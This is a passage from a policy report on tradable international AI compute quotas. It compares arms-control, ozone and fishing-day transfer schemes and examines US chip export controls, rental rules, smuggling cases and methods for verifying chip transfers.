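| How long a transfer lasts | Until the next notified change | One or more control periods | One year |
| Limit on one holder | A third of both groups' tanks | Until 1990, an extra 10 to 15 percent of 1986 output for most countries | None in the rules |

### Tank ceilings inside an alliance

The weapons treaty is the only one of the three between military rivals. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 1990 to make surprise attacks and large offensives harder, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2022). Each side could have up to 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, with similar limits on artillery, armoured vehicles, aircraft and attack helicopters.

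The members of each alliance divided its total among themselves, and under Article VII each state told all the others its maximum for every type of weapon. A state could "change the maximum levels of such holdings with 90-day advance notice", as Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (2023) paraphrases the rule. But if the change would take its alliance over the total, one or more other members had to lower their own maximums to match. If Belgium wanted 100 more tanks when NATO had no room left, the Netherlands could make room by lowering its maximum by 100, but Poland could not, because it belonged to the other alliance.

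The biggest redivision came before the treaty took effect. After the Soviet Union dissolved, its successor states met in Tashkent in May 1992 and split its ceilings among themselves. The Czech Republic and Slovakia later did the same with Czechoslovakia's. These states were dividing ceilings they had inherited, and no state is known to have sold one for money.

Moving a ceiling within an alliance could still have worried the other side if it put many more tanks in one country or close to the border. The treaty therefore limited any one state to 13,300 tanks, and set lower limits for zones at the northern and southern ends of the area, where one side might have tried to encircle the other. A compute treaty could easily limit each state's total in the same way, but the zone limits have no obvious equivalent, because a data centre is just as useful to its owner a thousand miles from the border.

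The groups soon stopped matching the real alliances. Article II defines one group as the states that had signed the Warsaw Treaty (FCDO 1993). Poland had signed it, so it stayed in the eastern group when it joined NATO in 1999. In principle, it could have passed part of its tank ceiling to Russia, but not to Germany, its new ally.

Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in 2007 and withdrew on 7 November 2023. Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023) reports that NATO members responded by saying they would suspend the treaty too, because they wouldn't keep to limits that Russia ignored. A state that had paid an ally for a higher ceiling would have been left with a right that nobody needed any more. Buyers of compute allowances would face the same risk, which is another reason for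 them to prefer short leases.

### Who makes the last CFCs?

States were much more relaxed about trading production rights under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators. According to UNEP's *Article 2*, any party may transfer "any portion of its calculated level of production" to another, provided that their total production stays within their combined limits. Both must notify the treaty's Secretariat.

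The Montreal Protocol let countries transfer production limits because half-empty factories were expensive to run. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that negotiators expected plants to become too small to be viable as production fell. From 1994, developed countries could make only a quarter of the CFCs they had made in 1986. Suppose two countries each had a plant that once made 100 tonnes and could now make only 25. If a plant must make 50 tonnes to cover its costs, one country can close its plant and transfer its 25 tonnes to the other.

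Companies used the rule but traded mostly at home. Mullins (1997), in *Lessons from Existing Trading Systems for International Greenhouse Gas Emission Trading*, reports that between 1992 and 1995 American firms traded 36 million kilograms internationally, in 20 trades, and 238 million kilograms with each other, so about 13 percent of the total crossed a border. European companies traded 20,000 to 40,000 tonnes in 1992 and 1993, much of it between EU member states.

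By January 1994 nobody had notified the Secretariat of a single transfer, although American firms alone had made five international trades. The companies treated their trades as commercially sensitive, and the Secretariat wasn't very concerned, because countries were keeping within their limits. Governments checked the trades instead. The US Environmental Protection Agency credited a firm with foreign production rights only after the seller's embassy had confirmed that its country's rights had fallen by the same amount. In the EU, the European Commission and the member states involved had to approve a transfer beforehand. The Commission refused one or two because they involved rights for future years that nobody had clearly defined.

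A rival in a compute treaty couldn't tolerate missing notices as easily. If it saw 50,000 extra chips in another country, it would need to know at once whether a lawful quota transfer covered them or they were the start of a breakout.

Selling CFC quotas to a rival was also less sensitive than selling compute quotas would be, because CFCs do the same damage to the ozone layer wherever they are released and producing them gives a country no military advantage. Developed countries had to stop nearly all production by 1996, so a buyer gained only a few years' output.

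The Montreal Protocol's transfer rule compares two countries' combined production with their combined limits, which is impossible if one of them has no limit. Developing countries had no production limits until 1999, and UNEP's *Transfer of Production Rights Under Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol* (1993) concluded that they would probably receive no transfers before then. A compute agreement would certainly need to bar transfers to states outside its cap, because such a state could otherwise take allowances from a member without any check on its total.

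### Selling fishing days to foreign fleets

The third scheme earns its members a great deal of money. The eight Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA), a group of Pacific island states that includes Kiribati, Papua New Guinea and Tuvalu, control some of the world's richest tuna waters. Their Vessel Day Scheme limits purse seiners, boats that surround schools of tuna with a net, to a combined 44,033 fishing days a year. Each government receives a share of the days and sells them to foreign fleets for at least $8,000 a day.

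The members' combined earnings rose from $160 million in 2010 to $502 million in 2024, according to the Republic of Kiribati's *Fishing License Revenues in Kiribati* (2026). The 2024 total is about $11,400 for each day under the cap, if all of it came from purse seiners. In 2015 the news site Saving Seafood reported that the price for American boats would rise from $9,380 to $12,600 a day. Its *PNA Tuna Fishing Nations Agree to Keep Vessel Day Managment Scheme* (2016) quotes a larger claim by PNA, that revenue rose more than 500 percent in six years. That rise must have started from a lower figure than Kiribati's $160 million. Some buyers resisted the scheme. Talks between Kiribati and the EU stalled in 2017 over whether European boats should pay by the day, and the two sides didn't agree until 2023.

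Members can also transfer fishing days to each other. The tuna move east towards Kiribati in El Niño years and west towards Papua New Guinea in La Niña years. Kiribati's catch fell from 590,000 tonnes in 2023 to 260,000 in 2024. Trading lets members use the days where the tuna are. Selling days instead of fish also protects the government's income, and Kiribati's licence revenue fell by only 2 percent in 2024.

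PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025) allows any two members to agree on a transfer of fishing days, which lasts for one calendar year. Members can't carry unused days into the next year. They can notify the scheme's administrator of a transfer up to a month after the year ends, so a member that has exceeded its limit can still cover the excess with another member's spare days. If it doesn't, it loses days the next year. The penalty is 120 percent of any excess of 100 days or more, so a member that is 300 days over loses 360.

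A limit on days becomes looser if boats catch more in a day. Under the scheme, a boat longer than 80 metres uses one and a half days for each day it fishes, and one shorter than 50 metres uses half a day, but better equipment doesn't add to the count. PNA calls the problem "effort creep". Each year its members hear a report on it and can respond by limiting boat size or the use of floating devices that attract tuna.

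It is unclear how much more fish a boat now catches in a day, because the rules give no rate and El Niño alone can double a country's catch. WCPFC, the region's fisheries commission, also notes that since 2011 some fleets have changed how they distinguish days spent searching for fish, which count, from days spent travelling, which don't. This lowered the commission's recorded total of fishing days. PNA exempts a licensed boat in transit only if the crew has stowed the gear and holds a straight course at a steady speed. A compute quota measured in chip-hours would have both problems, since chips get faster and a developer could describe a training run as maintenance.

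The Pacific scheme is the best evidence that rivals can share one cap. Fleets from China, South Korea and Taiwan supplied about two-thirds of Kiribati's fishing income between 2020 and 2024. But the islands own the limit, and it makes little difference to them which fleet buys a fishing day. States with spare compute allowances could form a similar group and set a minimum price to avoid undercutting each other. The United States and China would then have to bid against each other, and each might pay extra to keep allowances from the other, as in the story of state C.

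### Should trade stop at the edge of a bloc?

The European treaty let allies trade with each other but fixed each side's total. The same arrangement would suit compute fairly well. If an American bloc and a Chinese bloc each had 1,000 allowances, Japan could sell 50 to Britain without giving China a reason to object. The bloc would still need a limit on each member, because the United States could otherwise buy most of its allies' allowances and use them all for one training run.

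Separate markets would have separate prices. If an allowance cost $52 in one bloc and $80 in the other, anyone who found a way to move one across would make $28. The gap would also show how much computing value the separation was destroying. Membership would be a harder problem. India or the Gulf states might not want to join either side, and Poland's experience suggests that a treaty should let states change groups and take their quotas with them. A state whose ally switched sides would see its rival's total rise, so it would probably resist such a rule or demand a new division of the cap.

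A looser rule would allow trade between blocs but ban net transfers. Chinese firms could buy 40 allowances from the American bloc as long as Chinese holders sold 40 back the same year. This would let the blocs exchange allowances for different kinds of chip, but it wouldn't let computing move to the side that valued it more. Swaps between years would be awkward because better software makes next year's allowances more useful than this year's, so a fair swap would involve unequal numbers and look like a net transfer.

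Neutral states would also be a loophole, because the two blocs could trade through them. India, for example, could buy 50 allowances from the American bloc and sell 50 to China. Requiring neutral states to balance their sales and purchases with each bloc would close the loophole, but it would also stop poorer states from selling the spare allowances that gave them a reason to join. Letting neutral states sell a small net amount each year might be a tolerable compromise, though the two blocs would have to agree on who could buy those allowances.

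The third option is to let other parties veto a sale. In the first example, B would block C's sale to A without paying anything, so C could no longer earn money from threats. But B could also block a sale that was worth $2 to A and cost B only $1. A might pay B $1.50 to withdraw its veto, and both would gain a little if C charged almost nothing. If ten states each had a veto and each wanted 50 cents, the sale would fail even if most of them had nothing to lose.

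None of the three treaties gave uninvolved states a general veto over transfers. A compute agreement could instead give them 90 days' notice and a right to object only on stated grounds, for example that the buyer would exceed its own limit or had not accepted inspections. That would cover cases where outsiders can use the registry's records to show harm. But a government that objected to any increase in its rival's compute wouldn't be satisfied, and would probably insist on fixed bloc totals before signing.

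## What do chip export controls show about compute that crosses borders?

American export controls are the closest thing so far to national compute quotas. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in January 2025 it published a rule that set numerical limits for most other countries. But one government sets these limits and places none on itself, the world's total compute can keep growing, and a country can't sell its unused share to another.

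### Country caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the Framework for AI Diffusion. It put countries into three groups, a system that Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares to Allied rationing in the First World War. Eighteen partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy none. Dozens of others, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, each had a cap on the computing capacity they could import.

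BIS measured capacity in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has 15,832 TPP, so a country cap equivalent to 50,000 H100s would be about 790 million TPP.

A company in the middle group could exceed its country's cap if it was approved as a National Validated End-User. It could then import more than six times what the rule allowed for the whole country, or over 300,000 H100s in this example. To qualify, it had to tighten its compliance and reconsider its business with embargoed countries, so it got a larger share in exchange for security promises rather than money. Companies without approval had to compete for the national quota, and the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed described this competition as a race. Alaska's halibut boats competed in much the same way for a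 shared catch limit before each owner had a quota.

Under the US AI diffusion rule, small chip orders needed no licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit as 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. The country caps applied to licence applications, so small orders apparently didn't count towards them. Thirty separate firms could have imported about 51,000 H100s a year without a licence.

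The rule also limited where big cloud companies could put their chips. Those with worldwide approval had to keep at least 75 percent of their advanced chips in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. A company with a million H100s could place up to 250,000 of them in the middle group, spread over at least four countries. These limits didn't cap the total, so for every three chips the company added in the United States or partner countries, it could add one in the middle group.

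Companies from middle-group countries, some of which were American allies like Poland, objected that the rule put them at a disadvantage. Chip sellers objected more broadly to limits of this kind. Nvidia was still arguing in late 2026 that if the world's cloud companies have to rely on non-American chips, other countries will also build the AI models that run on them. In May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The country caps therefore never restricted anyone, and there is no evidence of how well they would have worked.

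### The H200 ceiling

In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. Under the licensing conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers have received 400,000 H200s, China and Macau can receive up to 200,000. The ceiling depends on American sales rather than on a judgment about how much compute China should have, so it stops rising once American customers switch to newer models.

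Besides capping exports of the chips, the US government requires them to pass through an American laboratory for testing and collects a 25 percent tariff when they enter the United States, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). Chinese importers must also screen their customers, including anyone who uses the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

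China seems to have used little of this ceiling, though no count of the chips it bought is known. In January 2026 Chinese officials reportedly asked technology companies to halt their H200 orders (Nusca, 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*). Tom's Hardware later reported, in *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*, that Beijing had refused to let companies buy them. Customers headquartered in China still provided $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026, about 8 percent of the total, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). That figure covers everything Nvidia sells, so it doesn't show how many H200s went to China.

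Beijing had a reason to hold back on foreign chips, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese ones. Under tradable quotas, a government in that position could sell the allowance it didn't want, but under export controls, unused allowance benefits nobody.

### Renting what they couldn't buy

Chinese companies could also do without the H200 because they were renting better chips abroad. In October 2023 BIS had banned sales of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going, but it had also advised that renting out computing capacity wasn't exporting. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He added that Malaysia was building about three gigawatts of data centres within a few years, as much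 as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He said ByteDance and other Chinese companies accounted for a lot of it.

BIS tried to close this route with an interim final rule, released on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. The rule also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so details may change. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or 334 of the newer B200s would exceed this limit, which is less than half of the Diffusion Rule's small-order allowance. BIS will judge each licence application on its merits rather than refuse it automatically.

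### What BIS counts

TPP measures speed, so the limit applies to how much capacity the customers can use at once, regardless of how long they use it. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year gets about 6.1 million chip-hours and stays below the limit, while one that rents 7,000 for a month gets 5.1 million and exceeds it. BIS also counts an H200 the same as an H100, although the H200 has more memory.

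Law firms give different descriptions of how access counts towards the limit. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS counts the access that companies covered by the rule receive at a data centre, which suggests adding the companies' access together. On that reading, three Chinese companies renting 300 H100s each would put the data centre over the limit. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to capacity provided to "a" company, which suggests counting each company separately, and each of the three would then be well below the limit. Either way, capacity in several buildings is counted together if the operator runs them as a single system.

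BIS now also says that the 2023 ban always covered a data centre where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the total compute. The two tests catch different data centres:

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half the compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 700 | No | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | Yes | No |
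| 10,000 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |

A company just below the new limit could perform roughly 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP a year, about a fortieth of what it takes to train a leading model. But the limit applies to each data centre or linked group, and BIS hasn't capped what one Chinese company, or China as a whole, may rent worldwide. A national quota would need such a cap, and someone would have to add up rentals from every provider.

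The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip that stays in the country hasn't been exported. It therefore doesn't limit how many chips a Chinese company can rent there. The rule also exempts data centres that provide such customers with computing only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or posts for users, if the exporter reports the arrangement. The same chips could train a language model, so the exemption depends on knowing what customers do with them.

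### Whose compute is it?

To apply the limit, a seller must get records from the data centre it supplies of how the data centre checked its own customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre won't provide these records, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a forbidden use, unless the seller can resolve the doubt first. A Singapore company with a Chinese parent counts as Chinese. BIS traces ownership partly to stop companies from avoiding the rule by spinning off subsidiaries.

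Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also covers a company with no Chinese owner if it rents chips and then trains a model for a Chinese company. Chips that a data centre already owns are covered if it later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Operators that were already providing more than the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

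An export regulator can be vague about ownership because it can demand a licence in doubtful cases, but a quota registry would have to assign every unit of compute to a state. If a Malaysian and a Chinese company each owned half of a joint venture that rented 1,000 chips, the registry would have to charge all the chips to one country or split them between the two, and the governments would probably disagree about how to do it.

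BIS may also lack the power to do some of this. WilmerHale notes that BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access, and that Congress hasn't passed it. Under BIS's new reading of the 2023 rule, companies that relied on the earlier advice may have broken the rule, and BIS wants them to report themselves.

Export controls still depend on where the chips go. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers likely transit points for banned sales. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), American-owned recipients are exempt if the supplier reports each month how many chips it sent, their TPP and who ultimately owns the recipient. Those reports would be useful for a chip register, though only one government receives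 them. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose chip imports and power use.

### Nvidia's reported 49 percent limit

On 3 November 2026, two weeks before the rule appeared, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had set its own limit. Citing five people with knowledge of the matter, the newspaper said Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* reports that the limit applies worldwide but only to new contracts, and that sales staff passed it on without any official document. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the story, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* (2026), and Nvidia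 neither confirmed nor denied it when AFP asked.

The retellings differ on what the percentage measures. Most refer to services, while TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* refers to revenue. Suppose a provider rents 400 chips to Chinese customers at $4 an hour and 600 to others at $2.50. The Chinese customers rent 40 percent of the chips but provide nearly 52 percent of the revenue, so the provider would comply with a limit on capacity but exceed the same limit on revenue.

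Nvidia's 49 percent limit falls just short of the "more than half" test that BIS now applies to the 2023 ban, so Nvidia may have been trying to keep its customers from falling under the ban. BIS's new limit is much tighter for a large provider. A cloud company with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 to Chinese customers under Nvidia's limit, but fewer than 800 under BIS's limit without a licence.

### What a scarce chip is worth

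TechRadar reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips costs about $600,000 on the international market, and that one reportedly sold in China for about $2.8 million in October 2026. Some dealers will risk smuggling at those prices, because they would still break even if officials seized nearly four out of every five racks, before counting fines or prison.

The known smuggling cases suggest the scale but don't give a total. American prosecutors have charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers into China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). At the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100-equivalents, that money would buy about 80,000 H100-equivalents, or half a percent of the world's stock. This estimate is rough because the servers may have held other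 chips at other prices, and no court has yet tested the charges.

Reuters examined more than 150 Chinese documents, such as procurement notices and building contracts. It found plans and facilities worth over $3 billion that depend on restricted Nvidia chips, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia* (2026). That sum includes construction and power supply, so the chips alone are worth less, and some of the facilities may never open. But neither prosecutors nor reporters can count shipments they haven't discovered.

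Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips to rent out, shows how hard it can be to tell whether chips were diverted to China or rented to Chinese customers from abroad. The company was spun off from a Chinese one. BIS started investigating in late 2024 whether it had diverted chips to China, and the investigation became public in October 2025, according to Mint's *Jensen Huang resigns* (2026). Malaysian officials are checking whether chips imported by its local subsidiary were then sent elsewhere. According to Observer, nobody has accused Nvidia of illegal sales. If Megaspeed kept its chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, it was doing what many cloud companies openly did before November 2026.

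Restricting rentals could make smuggling more profitable. Chinese companies had less reason to pay a large premium for smuggled chips when they could rent chips legally. If the November rule works, some of the demand for rentals will probably return to the black market. Nvidia has cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half this year, and its staff visit customers' data centres and verify contracts. But each buyer it removes also makes chips scarcer in China.

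Letting countries trade compute quotas would change who collects the premium. If China could lease allowances from another state, that state's government or firms would receive much of the $2.2 million a rack that now goes to dealers. More legal supply would probably also lower the premium. But a company that evaded the system would still save the full price of the allowance, so a high price would encourage the same kind of fraud.

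### Counting by place or by user

The Diffusion Rule counted a chip toward the country where it was located, regardless of who used it, while the November 2026 rule counts it by the customer's nationality. Under any quota, this choice can change which states comply. Suppose states A and B each have a quota of 100 chips and each run 100 at home, but companies from B rent 50 of A's. Both states comply if chips are counted by location, but if they are counted by user, A has 50 and B has 150, so B exceeds its quota without importing any chips.

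The problem would be worse if the two states used different methods. If A counted by user and B by place, A would report 50 chips and B would report 100, a total of 150, although 200 were running. If A counted by place and B by user, the total would be 250.

Counting chips by location is easier to inspect, but it doesn't cap how much compute a country's companies use. Counting by user would require foreign inspectors to see customer lists and ownership records, which cloud companies would resist. A compromise is to count chips by location and require foreign customers to transfer allowances to the host state. To rent A's 50 chips, B's companies would transfer 50 allowances to A for the length of the contract, leaving B with 50 for its own data centres. A could then install 50 more chips for its own companies, and each state's companies would be using 100 chips.

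## How could anyone verify a transfer of chips or compute hours?

An official can move an allowance between accounts in seconds, but the other parties will want proof that the hardware matches the new figures. The proof they need depends on whether the chips move to another country or stay where they are while a foreign firm uses them over the internet.

### Selling 10,000 chips

Suppose state A has 100,000 chips and state B has 80,000, each with one holding allowance per chip. A sells B 10,000 chips together with the allowances to hold them. Afterwards each state should have 90,000 chips, and the total should still be 180,000.

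Before a shipment leaves, inspectors have to establish which chips are in it. They could use a chip registry, which would record every chip's serial number, owner and site from manufacture to destruction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a registry to the accounts that inspectors keep of nuclear material.

Checking serial numbers isn't enough, because anyone can print a label. In the Super Micro smuggling case, prosecutors allege that the accused set up non-working replicas, with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, for inspectors to find. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) recount the case in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* and advise inspectors to compare people's credentials on arrival with those the company submitted beforehand, and to make sure the machines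 run.

A running chip offers better evidence because advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key, which lets each one answer a random challenge in a way that no other chip can. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that someone who extracts the key can make another chip pass as the registered one.

Researchers are therefore also trying to recognise chips by small physical differences that are harder to copy. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) compared two chips of the same model. Their average times to fetch data from memory were almost identical, but the timings varied across each chip in a different pattern, and a classifier told the two apart every time. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) matched new measurements of chips against stored ones, and picked the right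 chip 98.8 percent of the time from one measurement and every time from the better of two.

In a shipment of 10,000 chips, an error rate of 1.2 percent would mean about 120 wrong matches. Even with two measurements, the paper's margin of error allows for up to 150. All the chips in this test were already on file. An unregistered chip would have a closest match too, so inspectors would also need a rule for when a match is too poor to accept.

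If inspectors find the 10,000 registered chips in B, A can't still have them. Inspectors can test a random sample instead of every chip. If 500 of the chips were fakes, a sample of about 60 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only 100 were fakes, inspectors would need to test about 300 for the same chance.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that regulators could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate, which is probably too little time to fetch them from another country. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 percent a year in one study of 1,056 chips. At that rate B would replace 45 of its 10,000 new chips a year, so recalling another 60 would more than double the number it has to remove. Testing the chips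 on site would be less disruptive.

### Where is the chip now?

Once B has installed the chips, inspectors can check their location remotely. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a chip a challenge and times the reply. The signal can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the reply takes four thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because a bad connection can also cause the delay. GPS would be simpler, but its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

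Internet signals travel slower than light in a vacuum and rarely in a straight line, so inspectors could assume a more typical speed to narrow the area where a chip could be. A cheat with a private fibre line could then make a distant chip look close. Anyone who took over a landmark server could fake the timings. Remote checks also can't follow chips while they are switched off in a lorry or warehouse, so inspectors would have to rely on shipping papers, which people can forge.

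IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a location verification system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimated under $1 million for the software, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The top of that annual range is about 4 percent of the roughly $310 million that 10,000 H100s would cost at 2025 prices. Engineers have built a rough prototype for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own version.

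CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that combining remote checks with physical inspections is the most feasible option, but that the weaknesses of location checks have received too little attention. It recommends making one body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it changes hands several times. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, because chips sit inside servers in complicated installations and a location means little without context. Enforcing a quota mostly requires knowing which country a chip is in, which is easier to establish unless the data centre is near a border.

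A and B must also count their chips on the same dates. If A reports the day before the shipment leaves and B reports the day after it arrives, the total appears to be 190,000. If A reports after it leaves and B reports before it arrives, the total appears to be 170,000. During the journey, the chips are in neither state's data centres. The simplest rule would be to count them against A's allowances until inspectors confirm their arrival, which would also give A a reason to prevent their diversion.

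### American bills on chip location

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department a year to require some form of location check that shows whether an exported chip has gone to a banned destination. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reported on 18 November that lawmakers were still negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill and that the final text was due in December. No later decision is known.

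News reports describe the bill's requirements differently. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* cites a statement from supporters that the bill makes location verification compulsory, while ZDNet Korea reports that companies wouldn't have to fit tracking technology. Both can be right, because a company would have to verify where its chips are but might be able to do so with site visits. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the committee's version mentions "periodic" audits rather than random ones, so an owner might know when to hide the evidence.

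The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. He says they never put this in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

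The Senate has also passed and sent to the House a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Similar rewards could help verify compliance with a treaty, since an employee may know about chips that never appeared in any registry.

Neither bill would be enough for a quota system. The Chip Security Act covers chips abroad, but most of the world's advanced clusters are in the United States, and a rival would want to check those as well.

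### Renting 10,000 chips for a month

Now suppose the 10,000 chips stay in A. A cloud company from state C owns them, and a firm from B rents them for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Only data crosses a border, so inspectors have to establish who used the chips, how much computing was done and what it was for.

A cloud company knows who pays the bill, but that customer may be a front for someone else. The customer can also change after the chips are installed. The American rule of November 2026 covers such changes even when the chips' operator had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A compute registry would likewise have to record new customers as well as new chips.

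The customer can check some of the facts itself. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test that identifies a rented chip from its physical behaviour and uses timed signals to rule out false claims about where it is. A third party can repeat the location calculation from the same public measurement points. B's firm could use this to check that the chips it was spending allowances on were where they were claimed to be.

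To measure how much computing the firm did, Avellar and Grunewald would have cloud companies calculate

FLOP = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

where utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reached. At 990 trillion operations a second, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days could perform 2.57 × 10^25 FLOP at most. If nobody measured utilisation and the regulator assumed 50 percent, it would charge the firm for 1.28 × 10^25. If the true figure was 80 percent, the firm did 2.05 × 10^25, or 60 percent more than it paid for. Charging by the chip-hour would avoid this error, but would cost a firm with badly written software more for each useful calculation.

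Invoices become a weaker check once computing uses up allowances, because the customer and the provider can both gain by under-reporting it. If an allowance costs 50 cents per chip-hour and the two companies report only half of a rental of 7.2 million chip-hours, they save $1.8 million and can split it. Inspectors therefore need at least one measurement that neither company controls. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that cloud companies share information, since a customer could stay under a limit at each of several providers while exceeding it in total.

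### What was the computing for?

What the compute is used for matters if the cap treats training and inference differently, and it is the hardest thing to verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests connecting devices that both sides have inspected to the data centre's network and power supply. Network taps would copy random samples of data passing between servers, and sensors would record the chips' power use. Inspectors would look for signs of hidden work, such as declared jobs that run too slowly or chips that use more power than those jobs need.

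These signs would expose a large hidden training run more easily than a small one. If the firm from B said it was serving customers but spent 40 percent of its rented time training, the gap in power or speed would be large. At 2 percent, the gap might be no bigger than the ordinary variation between two truthfully reported runs.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could with five years of serious effort. They propose installing simple verification hardware in data centres and building a separate data centre that both sides trust to analyse the evidence. They assume that developers will be able to split training across many sites, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. They think states could already verify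 agreements to share chips, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. On this assessment, states may be able to verify the sale to B well before they can verify the rental.

### Who hands in the allowance?

When chips are rented, the state that hosts them, the company that owns them or the firm that uses them could surrender the allowances. After a sale between two states, the host, owner and user are often in the same state, but with rentals they aren't. If states choose different rules for who surrenders allowances, the same computing can be counted several times or not at all.

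| State | Its part in the rental | Counts the rental if it goes by | Leaves it out if it goes by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hosts the chips | Location | User |
| B | Home of the firm that rents them | User | Owner |
| C | Home of the company that owns them | Owner | Location |

If all three states use the rule in the third column, they report a total of 21.6 million chip-hours for a rental of 7.2 million. If all three use the rule in the last column, they report none, even though each has followed its own law.

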